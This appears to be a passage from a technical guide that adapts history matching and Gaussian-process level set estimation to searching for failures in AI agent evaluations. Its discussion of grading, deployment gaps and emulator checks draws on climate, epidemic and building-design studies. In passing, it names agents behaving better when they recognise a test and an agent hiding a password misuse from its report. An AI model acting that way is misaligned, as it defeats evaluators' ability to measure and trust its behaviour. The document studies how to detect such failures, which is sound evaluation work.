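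The reported gain in efficiency is about 50-fold. Most of it came from the first set of emulators, which raised the success rate from the unguided 0.8% to 24%, a factor of 30. Refitting added a factor of less than 3. Counting the first 500 runs, as anyone starting from nothing should, gives an overall gain of about 40-fold. But the unguided rate is based on four successes, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2%, so the gain in success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20-fold to 200-fold.

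A high success rate also does not show that the search found the whole plausible region, because Holden and colleagues made no guided runs at settings the emulators had ruled out. They accepted this because they wanted a varied collection of plausible climates for later experiments, and an incomplete region is still useful for that. It could also be enough for an evaluator who needs examples of failure to study, but not for one who must say which uses of an agent are safe.

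### One run at a time or in batches

The problem was much easier in the small climate model where 10 runs chosen one at a time beat 30 chosen in advance. Holden and colleagues varied two parameters, one for the temperature gradient that triggers convection and one for the effect of water vapour, and looked for settings that gave a global surface temperature between 294.5 and 295.5 kelvin. Rejection ABC accepted 106 of 1,000 random runs, so about a tenth of the space qualified. A GP fitted to 30 runs chosen in advance found the whole region with only slight uncertainty at its edge.

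Choosing runs one at a time therefore cut the number needed by a factor of 3. But this is a single example in two dimensions, and the comparison was with a design fixed before any run had finished. History matching uses the results of each wave of runs to choose the next, so the advantage over it, which Holden and colleagues did not measure, is probably smaller.

The total time the runs take also matters. Suppose each test is like the 14-hour agent run that cost \$251. Ten such runs in sequence cost \$2,510 and take nearly six days. Thirty runs in parallel cost \$7,530 and take 14 hours. If batches of five needed 15 runs to do equally well, they would cost \$3,765 and take 42 hours. An evaluator facing a release next week might reasonably pay for the batches.

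With many inputs, there is little choice but to make runs in batches. The 1,000 guided GENIE-1 runs used about 25 years of processor time, so making them one after another would have taken decades. Choosing each run separately would also have gained little, because one more run hardly changes a regression already fitted to 500. It helps most when there are few runs and each one can change the emulator's predictions.

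When an evaluator chooses runs in a batch, the result of one cannot guide the choice of another. If the evaluator picks the five inputs where the emulator is least certain, all five may lie close together and give nearly the same information. Holden and colleagues note that the best batch is hard to find, but that even an imperfect one can be much better than spreading runs evenly. A GP's variance does not depend on the scores, so the evaluator can avoid the worst duplication by choosing one input, reducing the variance around it as if the run had already happened, and then choosing the next.

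The GENIE-1 team also added results as they arrived instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. This keeps every machine busy and would suit agent evaluations, where one task may take an hour and another a day. But quick runs come back first, so early refits of the emulator may include too few long tasks.

### The HIV model

The hardest of these problems involved Mukwano, a simulator of sexual partnerships and the spread of HIV among individuals in rural Uganda. In *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (2015), Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues searched 22 inputs, such as how often people form new partnerships, for settings that matched 18 measurements. These included the population size in 2008 and the share of men and women with HIV in three separate years. One run took between 10 minutes and 3 hours.

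The first wave used 220 inputs to fit the emulators and 20 to check them. Mukwano's outputs vary randomly between runs, so the team ran it 100 times at each input and emulated the average. Emulators for two of the 18 outputs failed their checks, so the team left those outputs out of the first cut and added them later. From the fourth wave on, each wave used 500 inputs.

After nine waves, the retained region was about $10^{-11}$ of the original space. The team tested 500 more inputs from this region, and 65% gave an acceptable match to all 18 measurements.

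Moderate cuts to each input can produce a volume this small. In 22 dimensions, keeping just under a third of each input's range leaves about $10^{-11}$ of the volume. Andrianakis and colleagues found that they could learn almost nothing from the data about nine of the inputs. Cutting only the other 13, each to a seventh of its range, would have left about the same volume. A random search would still have had almost no chance of landing in the region, so it is not a useful competitor here.

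### ABC and history matching on the same simulator

*Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (Vernon, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that an advanced form of approximate Bayesian computation could not find any region that fitted the data on a 22-dimensional epidemiology model, and that history matching found many good matches with about half as many runs. *Approximate Bayesian Computation and Simulation-Based Inference for Complex Stochastic Epidemic Models* (McKinley, Vernon and colleagues, 2018) gives the details, which favour history matching less clearly.

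The simulator was Mukwano again. The competing method, ABC with sequential Monte Carlo (ABC-SMC), is much stronger than rejection ABC. It keeps a population of parameter values, makes small random changes to them, runs the simulator at the new values and keeps those whose outputs are close enough to the data. The tolerance gets stricter with each generation. McKinley and colleagues started with 22,000 parameter values and required each run to match all 18 measurements at once.

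As the tolerances tightened, the share of runs that passed fell from 78% in the first generation to 15% in the eleventh. That last generation took 142,764 runs and almost two days on a computing cluster. It brought the total to 800,319 runs, compared with about 355,000 for the history match. Most outputs were still getting closer to the data, but more and more slowly, and one output, the share of men with a single short-term partnership, remained far too low.

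McKinley and colleagues compared the results by applying the tolerances from the eleventh ABC generation to the inputs in the final wave of the history match. When outputs were averaged over repeated runs, 48% of the inputs passed. 41% of the individual runs passed, which is the fairer comparison with ABC's 15% because ABC used only one run for each parameter value. They then applied the stricter tolerances that were ABC's target. None of the history-matching runs met all 18, although each output met its own tolerance in at least 15% of runs.

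ABC had not reached its targets when the team stopped it, and by the strictest standard history matching had not succeeded either. The 65% success rate that Andrianakis and colleagues reported is consistent with this, because their test also allowed for model discrepancy and random variation between runs. History matching still got closer to the data than ABC did, with less than half the runs.

The same eight researchers ran the history match and the later comparison, and several of them had helped develop history matching. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but specialists in ABC might have chosen a better distance measure or tolerance schedule. McKinley and colleagues say it is unclear whether ABC was moving slowly towards the region that history matching had found or towards a slightly different one.

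| Simulator | Inputs | Runs with emulators | Competitor | Runs by competitor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricker (Wilkinson) | 3 | 350,000 | MCMC, 500 runs per step | 50 million | 140-fold |
| Primate fossils (Wilkinson) | 5 | 1.28 million | Rejection ABC | 13.6 million | 11-fold |
| GENIE-1 (Holden and colleagues) | 24 | 1,500 | Evenly spread runs | 59,000, extrapolated from 500 | 40-fold |
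| Mukwano (McKinley and colleagues) | 22 | 355,000 | ABC-SMC | 800,319, stopped early | More than 2-fold |

The last row probably understates the saving, since ABC-SMC would have needed many more runs to match the data as closely. Of the four competitors, ABC-SMC most resembles adaptive red-teaming, because it uses earlier results to decide where to look next. An evaluator who already searches adaptively should expect a saving closer to the last row than to the first.

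### Whether the two methods answer the same question

In one special case, ABC and history matching look for exactly the same set of inputs. Let $A$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Holden and colleagues point out that if the prior is uniform, the simulator is deterministic and ABC accepts a run whenever its output is in $A$, the ABC posterior is

$$\pi_{\text{ABC}}(x) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

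ABC then draws inputs evenly from the set that history matching tries to enclose. If $A$ contains every score of λ or more, that set is the failure region.

ABC and history matching give different information when the simulator is random. If an agent fails 90% of the time on one scenario and 30% on another, ABC would accept the first three times as often, so its sample shows how likely each failure is. History matching only determines whether each scenario stays in the search, and it might keep both.

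Vernon, Liu and colleagues object that the resemblance is superficial because the methods have different goals. ABC is used to approximate a probability distribution, and the approximation becomes exact only as the tolerance shrinks to zero. History matching is used only to discard inputs that clearly disagree with the data, and its tolerances come from measurement error and model discrepancy, which never shrink to zero. In their view, someone who gives ABC a meaningful minimum tolerance is arguably no longer doing ABC.

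The objection matters when comparing numbers of runs, because a method that answers an easier question should need fewer. It barely applies to Wilkinson's results, since both methods there produced a posterior. It applies more to Mukwano, where ABC was meant to estimate how probable each input was and history matching was not. The check against shared tolerances partly answers the objection, because it measures only how often inputs from each method match the data.

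A history match can also end with an empty region, whereas a standard Bayesian calibration always gives some probability to inputs that history matching would discard, according to *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020). For an evaluator, an empty region would mean that the emulators predict no failures anywhere in the test space. This result would be important if the emulators were accurate, but dangerous if they had missed a narrow pocket of failures.

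McKinley and colleagues recommend using history matching before ABC, not instead of it. Andrianakis and colleagues also estimated a posterior after history matching. They drew 200,000 candidates from a normal distribution fitted to the retained inputs, weighted them by the likelihood that the emulators predicted, and drew 10,000 samples from them in proportion to those weights. This required no new simulator runs. An evaluator could use similar weighting to estimate how often users would encounter the failures in a retained region, provided the emulators were accurate there and the cuts had not removed other failures.

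### Conditions that the successes share

All these simulators have numerical inputs with known ranges, and the emulated quantity varied fairly smoothly with those inputs. Wilkinson says the log-likelihood must be smooth. The simulator itself can be nearly chaotic, as the Ricker model is, as long as an average or a likelihood calculated from many runs is smooth.

Poor runs were also informative in these studies. None of the first-wave runs on Galform was acceptable, and the first-wave runs on Mukwano missed the HIV data entirely, but they showed which way the outputs moved as the inputs changed. Emulators can therefore help most when acceptable inputs are rare, because they can follow a trend towards a region that random sampling would find only by chance. This works if the trend extends far beyond the region, but an emulator would have no trend to follow towards a small pocket of failures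 surrounded by ordinary scores.

The teams could also run a large first wave. Holden and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 10 runs for each active input, and Mukwano's 220 input settings for 22 dimensions match it exactly. GENIE-1 and Galform needed only one run at each setting because their outputs are deterministic or nearly so, while the random simulators needed between 100 and 100,000. At \$1.84 per agent run, a first wave as large as Mukwano's 24,000 runs would cost about \$44,000, and all 355,000 runs would cost about \$650,000. An AI evaluation could afford far fewer repeats, so its emulator would have to work with much noisier scores.

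People supervised every search closely. Wilkinson chose a sixth-order polynomial for the last Ricker wave and set the thresholds after exploring the shape of the likelihood. Andrianakis and colleagues changed their cutoffs, their allowance for model discrepancy and the number of inputs per wave during the search. The counts of simulator runs leave out this work, which may take longer than the runs themselves when each run is short.

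## Setting up an AI evaluation so that an emulator can learn from it

AI evaluations rarely start out in a form that suits an emulator. Their inputs are usually texts, many graders record only pass or fail, and repeated runs are expensive. But the evaluator designs both the tests and the grading, and so can change much of this before the first run.

### Translating the terms

History matching assumes that a simulator is related to the world by $z = f(x) + d + e$, where $d$ is the model discrepancy and $e$ is the measurement error (Kimpton, Challenor and Salter, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*). Each term has a rough counterpart in an AI evaluation.

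| History matching | AI evaluation | Where the translation is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The model under evaluation plus its grader | A new version of either one is a new simulator, so old runs may mislead |
| Parameters $x$ | Features of the test, such as task length | Many different prompts share the same features |
| Measurement $z$ | Threshold λ | The evaluator chooses λ, and scores above it count too |
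| Observation error | Grader error | It affects the score, not the target, and may depend on $x$ |
| Model discrepancy | Gap between test and deployment | It may lean in one direction |
| Retained region | Scenarios that could still reach λ | It contains the suspected failures, not the good settings |

Grader error needs the most care because it may well depend on the scenario. An AI judge might miss a hidden action in a 200-page transcript that it would catch in a short one. By contrast, Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2016), in *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission*, could treat measurement error as independent of the simulator's inputs, because it came from surveys of the real population. Random grading errors already show up as variation between repeated runs, so a separate term for grader error would count them twice if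 it included them. That term should cover only errors that recur whenever the same kind of transcript appears. An evaluator can estimate these by asking people to regrade a sample.

The deployment gap is harder to estimate because nobody has graded the agent's behaviour in deployment. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2020), in *Future Proofing a Building Design Using History Matching Inspired Level-Set Techniques*, note that adding a constant variance for discrepancy is easy but not enough if the discrepancy varies across inputs or has a non-zero mean. Both seem likely for AI agents. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its deployment scores will tend to be higher than its test scores, and a larger variance will not correct that bias. An evaluator who expects a bias of one point should lower λ by one point and also allow for uncertainty in that estimate.

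### The cut for failures

Suppose that the evaluator has corrected any known bias. The score that a scenario would earn in deployment, with perfect grading, is then $m(x)$ plus three errors with mean zero: the emulator's, the grader's and the deployment gap. If these are independent, their variances add up to $s^2(x) + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_d^2$. For the scenario to be a failure, the errors must together make up the distance from $m(x)$ to λ. Dividing that distance by their combined standard deviation gives the implausibility:

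$$I(x) = \frac{\lambda - m(x)}{\sqrt{s^2(x) + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_d^2}}$$

The search cuts a scenario when $I(x)$ exceeds 3. If the errors are normal, a scenario at the cutoff has about a 1 in 740 chance of being a failure. Without the two extra variances, this cutoff is the same as the earlier rule $m(x) + 3s(x) < \lambda$.

The extra variances can change which scenarios the search removes. In the coding-agent example, the search removed the 5.5-hour task because its implausibility was 3.4. If $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_d$ are each half a point, the implausibility falls to 2.6 and the task stays. The extra variances also limit how much the search can remove. Even with a perfect emulator, a search for scores of 7 would keep every scenario with a score above about 4.9.

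Andrianakis and colleagues also needed the variance between repeated runs in the denominator, because the real epidemic happened only once and they were comparing the data with a single run. A failure region defined by the average score does not need this term, because noise between runs already affects $s^2(x)$. An evaluator worried about a single terrible run should change the score, for example to the share of runs that reach 7.

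### Above, below and undecided

A negative implausibility means the predicted score is already above λ. If it is below −3, the scenario is almost certainly a failure, and more runs there would add little to the map. Baker and colleagues looked for building designs with less than a 1% chance of overheating and low average heating use in the climate of 2080. They likewise stopped simulating designs that were clearly acceptable, as well as those that clearly were not.

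Machine-learning researchers call this problem level set estimation. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that sorts a list of inputs into above the threshold, below it and undecided. It fits one Gaussian process to all the runs and gives every input a confidence interval, $m(x)$ plus or minus a multiple of $s(x)$. The algorithm classifies an input if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, within a small tolerance, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The next run goes to the undecided input with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the input's interval.

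In the coding-agent example, with a multiple of 3 and no extra variances, the interval for a 10-hour task runs from −1.6 to 9.7, so its ambiguity is 2.7. The ambiguity for an 8.5-hour task is 2.3, so of the two, the algorithm would test the 10-hour task next, although its predicted score is lower.

Gotovos and colleagues used the multiple of 3 in their experiments, which makes their test for "below" almost the same as an implausibility cut. Their proof of accuracy requires a larger multiple, about 6.6 by the hundredth run for 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the kernel is correct, which an evaluator can't know. Classifications are permanent, as in history matching, so an overconfident emulator does the same damage in both methods.

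The main difference is that level set estimation normally chooses one run at a time, while history matching works in waves and refits the emulator to a smaller region. Level set estimation can also choose runs in batches, which makes the two more alike. On measurements of network delay and of algae in Lake Zurich, Gotovos and colleagues found that batches of 30 did only slightly worse than single runs, provided that each choice allowed for the others in its batch. Taking the 30 most ambiguous inputs did much worse. Baker and colleagues observe that nobody has thoroughly compared history matching with the alternatives, so there is little evidence that either approach is generally better.

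Some later methods drop the undecided group. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) classifies every input by whether $m(x)$ is above the threshold. This is poorly suited to a safety evaluation, because a scenario far from any run would count as safe whenever the emulator's starting mean was below λ.

### Choosing a score with a slope

An emulator finds failures by following a trend towards them, and pass/fail results can hide that trend. Suppose three scenarios have average scores of 1, 3 and 5, individual runs are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and a run fails if it reaches 7. The chance of failure is about one in a billion for the first scenario, 1 in 30,000 for the second and 1 in 44 for the third. After ten runs of each, the average scores would show a clear rise, but an evaluator who recorded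 only pass or fail would most likely have 30 passes and no reason to prefer one scenario to another.

*Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) measured this loss on artificial functions by comparing ordinary Gaussian processes with classifiers given only whether each result was above or below the threshold. On a six-dimensional function with 1,000 runs and little noise, the ordinary emulator misclassified 3.8% of the space and the classifier 8.0%. With very uneven, heavy-tailed noise, the error rates were 11.7% and 11.1%. A graded score is therefore most useful when it is fairly reliable, and reducing it to pass/fail loses nothing if the grades are erratic enough.

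The simplest graded score is a rubric, such as the coding agent's scale from 0 to 10. It helps only if the middle grades are meaningful. If a judge gives nearly every transcript a 0 or a 10, the scale provides little more information than pass/fail. The evaluator can check for this on a small batch of runs before fitting an emulator.

Partial progress works as a score for failures that happen in steps. To misuse a password, an agent might have to find it, try it, succeed in logging in and then leave the login out of its report. An agent that stops after the second step is closer to failure than one that never looked. But early steps can be innocent. If agents often open the file with the password for good reasons, the score will lead the search to scenarios that score highly but never produce failures.

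Using the share of repeated runs that fail as the score requires no new grading. The threshold λ is then a share, such as 20%. This score varies between inputs only where failures are common enough to appear in the repeats, so it doesn't help with failures that occur once in thousands of samples.

Some runs produce no usable score, perhaps because the agent refuses the task or the test software crashes. Recording these as 0 would create an artificial sudden drop in the data. Kimpton and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted to predict how long wolves would take to die out in a simulation of wolves and sheep, because for some inputs the wolves never died out. They first fitted a classifier to map where the output existed, and then fitted an emulator to the runs that had one. An evaluator could do the same with refusals, as long as they don't mark the region of refusals as tested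 on the final map.

### How many repeats

If a scenario fails with probability $p$, the share of failures over $n$ independent repeats has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| True failure share | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 25 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 17.9 points | 12.6 points | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
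| 50% | 22.4 points | 15.8 points | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |

If λ is 20%, a scenario that fails 5% of the time is 15 percentage points below the threshold. Using only that scenario's own runs, it takes 19 repeats to make this gap three standard errors wide, which costs about \$35 at \$1.84 per run. A graded score can need far fewer repeats. For example, if a scenario's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 7, three repeats are enough.

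With few repeats, the estimated standard error can also be far too small. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten repeats. The observed failure share is then 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0, and an emulator that used this value would treat the result as exact. A common correction adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the count. Ten clean runs then give an estimated failure share of 8% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which much better reflects the uncertainty that remains after ten runs.

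It is usually better to write a new task with the same settings for each repeat than to rerun one task. When an evaluator describes scenarios by task length and number of tools, thousands of different tasks fit the same description. Ten runs of one task average out the agent's randomness, but not the peculiarities of that task. With a new task for each repeat, the measured noise includes both the agent's randomness and the differences between tasks.

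An evaluator also has to decide whether to spend ten runs on one scenario or one run on each of ten neighbours. A GP pools nearby results, so an evaluator who spreads the runs out often learns as much about the average score and covers more scenarios. Repeats are better for measuring the noise. Kimpton and colleagues used a method that chooses a new input or a repeat at each step, whichever would reduce the average prediction error more. It put more of the repeats in the corner where the wolf simulation was noisiest. For agents, a ten-hour task may also cost ten times as much as a one-hour task. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) gives a level-set method that accounts for both the cost and the noise of each input.

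### Emulating the variance

Noise usually differs across the test space. An agent may refuse one request every time and handle another unpredictably. The nine-wave search of Mukwano, the HIV simulator, used a single noise variance everywhere, the 90th percentile of the variances measured at all the tested inputs. This was cautious, but it overstated the noise at most inputs, which lowered their implausibility and kept many bad inputs in the search.

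In the 2016 study, Andrianakis and colleagues still made 100 runs at each input, but used one GP to predict the mean of the results and a second to predict the logarithm of their variance. Using the logarithm keeps the predicted variance positive, and its distribution is closer to normal than that of the variance itself. The predicted variance then replaced the fixed value in the implausibility formula.

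The new search reached the old one's success rate after six waves instead of nine. It took 201,700 simulator runs, 43% fewer than the old search's 351,700. Total time fell from 13.2 days to 9.4, even though the extra emulators raised the staff time for each wave from four hours to six.

The saving will probably be smaller in an AI evaluation. In the later waves for Mukwano, the variance between runs was the largest term in the implausibility denominator, so estimating it better allowed much larger cuts. A search based on average scores doesn't have that term, and noise affects it only through $s^2(x)$.

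Using fewer than 100 repeats takes less computation but makes the variance estimate less reliable. If the noise is normal, the estimate's relative standard error is 14% with 100 runs and 71% with five, which is too unreliable to emulate directly. Kimpton and colleagues recommend a different method when repeats are scarce. The program hetGP estimates the average and the noise together, using neighbouring inputs as well as repeats. It treats its noise estimates as exact, so it slightly understates the uncertainty.

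Andrianakis and colleagues suggest running enough repeats to make the variance of their average smaller than the variance of the measurement error. By the same reasoning, if the grader's recurring error is half a point and single runs vary by 2 points, going beyond about 16 repeats would gain little, and the money would be better spent on improving the grading.

### Choosing coordinates

An emulator uses the distance between tests to predict their results. If two tests are close in its coordinates but have unrelated results, it will make confident predictions from irrelevant runs.

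Numerical scenario settings are the natural choice when the evaluator builds the tests. The evaluator knows their ranges and can create a test at any point within them, and the resulting map is easy to read. A developer can act on a finding such as "failures begin when the task exceeds six hours and the instructions conflict sharply." But the map can show only how failures vary with the chosen settings. If failures depend on the tone of the request and tone is not a setting, the emulator can model the resulting variation only as noise.

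Some settings are not naturally numbers. An evaluator can ask people to rate how sharply two instructions conflict, but a step from 1 to 2 may then matter much more than a step from 4 to 5. For a yes/no setting, such as whether the agent has a browser, an evaluator can use Baker and colleagues' method. One of their inputs was double or triple glazing, and they multiplied the correlation between two designs by a constant factor if the glazing differed. The data determine the factor, so the emulator can share as much information between the two versions as the results justify. Fitting a separate emulator to each version is simpler but takes more runs.

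Changing a setting can also make the score jump. For example, an agent that needs four tools to do something forbidden can't do it with three. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that GP methods for level sets assume a continuous output. If the evaluator knows where the jump is, fitting a separate emulator on each side is safest.

Text embeddings suit an existing collection of prompts. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. This requires no design work and covers prompts that no one has tested. However, similar meaning does not guarantee similar behaviour. A harmful request and a harmless question about the same chemical may have similar embeddings. The evaluator cannot easily turn a point in the embedding space back into a prompt, so the search can only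 rule out prompts in the collection, not create new ones where the emulator is uncertain. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes distances less informative.

The third option is to describe each item by how earlier models scored on it. Two questions that the same models got wrong are then close together, whatever their wording. These coordinates measure difficulty directly, and there is only one per earlier model. Huang and colleagues tried both these scores and embeddings when estimating the overall error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1% of each benchmark. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points with other models' scores, 10.6 with unmodified embeddings, and 6.7 with random sampling.

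Scores from earlier models have a serious flaw for finding new failures, though. In Huang and colleagues' version, the GP's initial variance for an item is the variance of the earlier models' scores on it. If every earlier model passed the item, its predicted failure score and standard deviation are both 0. An implausibility cut based on $s(x)$ alone would remove the item before the new model was tested on it. Failures that first appear in a new model are often the ones an evaluator most wants to find. A minimum variance for every item would prevent the automatic cut, but the coordinates still wouldn't show where to look for these failures.

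If some graded runs already exist, the evaluator can easily check the coordinates by pairing each test with its nearest neighbour and seeing whether their scores are more alike than those of random pairs. If they aren't, no choice of kernel will make the emulator predict well.

### Gaussian or Bernoulli

The observation model describes how individual results scatter around the value the emulator predicts. The formulas so far assume Gaussian noise. This is reasonable for an average over several graded runs, since averages tend towards a normal distribution, but it poorly describes single results that can only be 0 or 1.

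The error matters most for $s(x)$. Suppose 5% of all runs fail, and the emulator uses a single noise variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. At a scenario that fails half the time, the true variance is 0.25, five times as large. The emulator is therefore overconfident where failures are common, and it gives a few lucky passes there too much weight. If its uncertainty at that scenario comes mainly from noise, $s(x)$ is too small by a factor of about 2.3, and a calculated implausibility of 3 should be about 1.3.

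A Bernoulli model treats each run as a weighted coin toss. The GP describes a hidden quantity $g(x)$ that can take any value, and the failure probability is $\Phi(g(x))$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) uses this model for experiments on human perception, in which people report whether they noticed a stimulus. A threshold on the probability becomes a threshold on the hidden scale, so the implausibility cut still works. For λ = 20%, the hidden threshold is −0.84. If the emulator predicts a hidden value of −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the implausibility is 3.3 and the search removes the scenario. With a standard deviation of 1, the implausibility is 1.7 and the scenario stays.

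This model has no exact formula for the mean and variance, so software has to approximate them. The uncertainty depends on the results of the runs as well as their inputs, so it is harder to plan a batch in advance. Letham and colleagues solved part of this planning problem by deriving exact formulas for how one more pass or failure at a given input would change the probability that any other input is beyond the threshold.

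A Bernoulli model is not necessarily better calibrated either. When Lyu and colleagues had few runs, their classifier's true error rate was very high, and much higher than it predicted. Huang and colleagues kept Gaussian noise for their pass/fail scores because it gave exact formulas, and a GP classifier often did worse in their tests. But they were estimating a benchmark average, where errors at individual items can cancel out, and an implausibility cut depends on $s(x)$ being right at each item.

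An evaluator may learn little from pass/fail results, as the building study shows. Baker and colleagues used a Bernoulli model for overheating and ran 1,500 simulations in three waves, two per design. They could rule out almost 94% of designs as unacceptable but confirm only 0.0019% as acceptable. In a search for AI failures, cutting a scenario means claiming that it is safe, which corresponds to the much harder task of confirming that a design is acceptable. The comparison is not exact, because an acceptable building also had to meet the heating limit. Still, an evaluator with a 1% threshold and two pass/fail runs per scenario should expect to cut very little.

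Noise in graded scores can also cause problems. An agent might score 1 on nine runs and 10 on the tenth. Lyu and colleagues found that an emulator with Student-t noise, which allows for occasional extreme results, had the lowest error in eight of their twelve test cases. It does this by largely ignoring outliers, which is sensible if they are measurement errors, but here the 10 may be a real failure. The evaluator should read the transcripts of the extreme runs before using such a model. If the failures are real, it is safer to use a Bernoulli model for the share of runs that reach λ than to use an average that discounts them.

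## A worked run in three waves, and how to check what was cut

In this invented example, an evaluator has written 10,000 scenarios for the coding agent and grades each run from 0 to 1, with λ set to 0.70. Fifty of the scenarios (0.5%) would score 0.70 or more, but the evaluator does not know how many or which ones. For simplicity, the example assumes that one run gives a scenario's exact score and that grader error and the deployment gap are both zero. The search then cuts a scenario when $m(x) + 3s(x) < 0.70$.

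### The cut applied to three scenarios

| Scenario | Wave | $m(x)$ | $s(x)$ | $m(x) + 3s(x)$ | Implausibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | Cut |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 2.3 | Keep |
| C | 1 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.6 | Keep |
| B | 2 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 5.8 | Cut |

After the first wave, C stays because its predicted score is close to the threshold, while B stays only because the emulator has few runs near it. The second wave adds runs near B. Its predicted score remains 0.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.06, so the search cuts B.

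C is harder to remove. Even if its standard deviation fell to 0.03, its optimistic score would be 0.71, so C would stay. The evaluator will probably have to run the agent on C to find out whether it fails.

### Counting the runs

Each wave has 100 runs. Suppose for now that the search never cuts a failure.

| After wave | Runs so far | Scenarios retained | Failures among them | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
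| Start | 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 50 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 50 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 50 | 33% |

The evaluator then runs the agent on the remaining 150 scenarios and finds all 50 failures. The total is 450 runs, or slightly fewer, because the evaluator will already have tested some of the 150 in earlier waves.

If the evaluator instead tests scenarios in random order without repeats, the $k$-th of $K$ failures among $N$ scenarios turns up on average after

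$$\frac{k(N+1)}{K+1}$$

runs. Finding 45 of the 50 takes about 8,800 runs, almost 20 times as many as the staged search. At \$1.84 per run, that is about \$16,000 instead of \$830.

The gain is much smaller for an evaluator who needs only one failure. Random testing finds its first failure after about 196 runs, and the staged search after about 110. The first wave is close to random testing and has only a 40% chance of including a failure. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from mapping the failures.

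Galform's waves made cuts of a similar size, but each used 10 to 20 times as many runs. A hundred runs could cut as much only if the score varied smoothly with a few settings.

### When each wave loses some failures

Now suppose each wave keeps only 90% of the failures that reach it. The number of failures falls from 50 to 45, then to about 40, and then to about 36 in the last 150 scenarios. The search has discarded the other 14.

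The search still takes far fewer runs than random testing, which would need about 7,100 to find 36 failures. But the search appears to the evaluator to have worked, because almost a quarter of the final runs fail and none of the 450 results shows that the cuts removed any failures. To end with 45 of the 50 failures, each wave would have to keep 96.5% of those that reach it.

The losses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Failures in the same pocket have similar settings, so an emulator that underestimates one will probably underestimate its neighbours. A wave that keeps 90% of the failures may keep every failure in the large pockets and lose a small pocket completely. The evaluator therefore needs to check the emulator before each cut and the discarded scenarios after the last cut.

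### Held-out runs

In each wave, the evaluator sets aside some runs, say 20 of the 100, and fits the emulator to the rest. *Emulation and History Matching Using the hmer Package* (Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks whether each set-aside result lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of the prediction, whether the emulator and the actual result lead to the same decision, and how large the errors are relative to the stated uncertainty. If there are no runs to spare, the software predicts each run from all the others.

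When the decisions disagree, wrongly cutting a scenario is more serious than wrongly keeping one, because a later wave can still remove a harmless scenario. But as with Galform's diagnostic runs, the held-out runs contain too few failures to reveal many wrong cuts. In this example, 20 held-out runs contain an average of 0.1 failures in the first wave, 0.3 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

Most of the evidence must therefore come from ordinary scores. Errors matter most near the threshold, so the evaluator might look separately at held-out scenarios with predicted scores above 0.4. Selecting them by their actual scores would be misleading, because high-scoring scenarios are disproportionately those that the emulator underestimated, even if its uncertainties are correct.

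### Standardised errors

The standardised error of a held-out run is

$$e_i = \frac{y_i - m(x_i)}{\sqrt{s^2(x_i) + v^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the score and $v^2$ is the noise variance, which is zero in the invented example. If a scenario like B, with a prediction of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15, scores 0.74, its standardised error is 2.6. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, treat an error above 2 in either direction as a sign of conflict, though an isolated one may be chance or a local problem. About one of 20 held-out runs should exceed 2 by chance. A few more runs nearby can show whether there is a local problem.

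Individual errors can look fine when the emulator is wrong. Bastos and O'Hagan fitted an emulator to 20 runs of a function with two inputs and checked it on 25 more. Of the 25 results, 23 lay inside their 95% intervals, and the sum of the squared errors was 24.4, almost exactly the expected 25. But this sum treats the errors as independent, and an emulator's errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the correlation:

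$$D = (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})^{\top} V^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

Here $V$ holds the emulator's covariances between the held-out results. The expected value of $D$ was again 25, but the actual value was 70.4.

For example, suppose the errors at two neighbouring scenarios should have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5, $D$ is 2.4, close to the expected 2. If one is 1.5 and the other −1.5, $D$ is 45. Neither error is alarming alone, but the pair contradicts the emulator's high-confidence prediction that the two scores would move together.

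In Bastos and O'Hagan's example, the emulator had too long a length-scale for one input and too few runs at low values of that input. They refitted it to all 45 runs and five new ones from the affected area. The length-scale fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and the emulator did much better on a new check, though $D$ was still higher than expected.

### Checks when the agent is random

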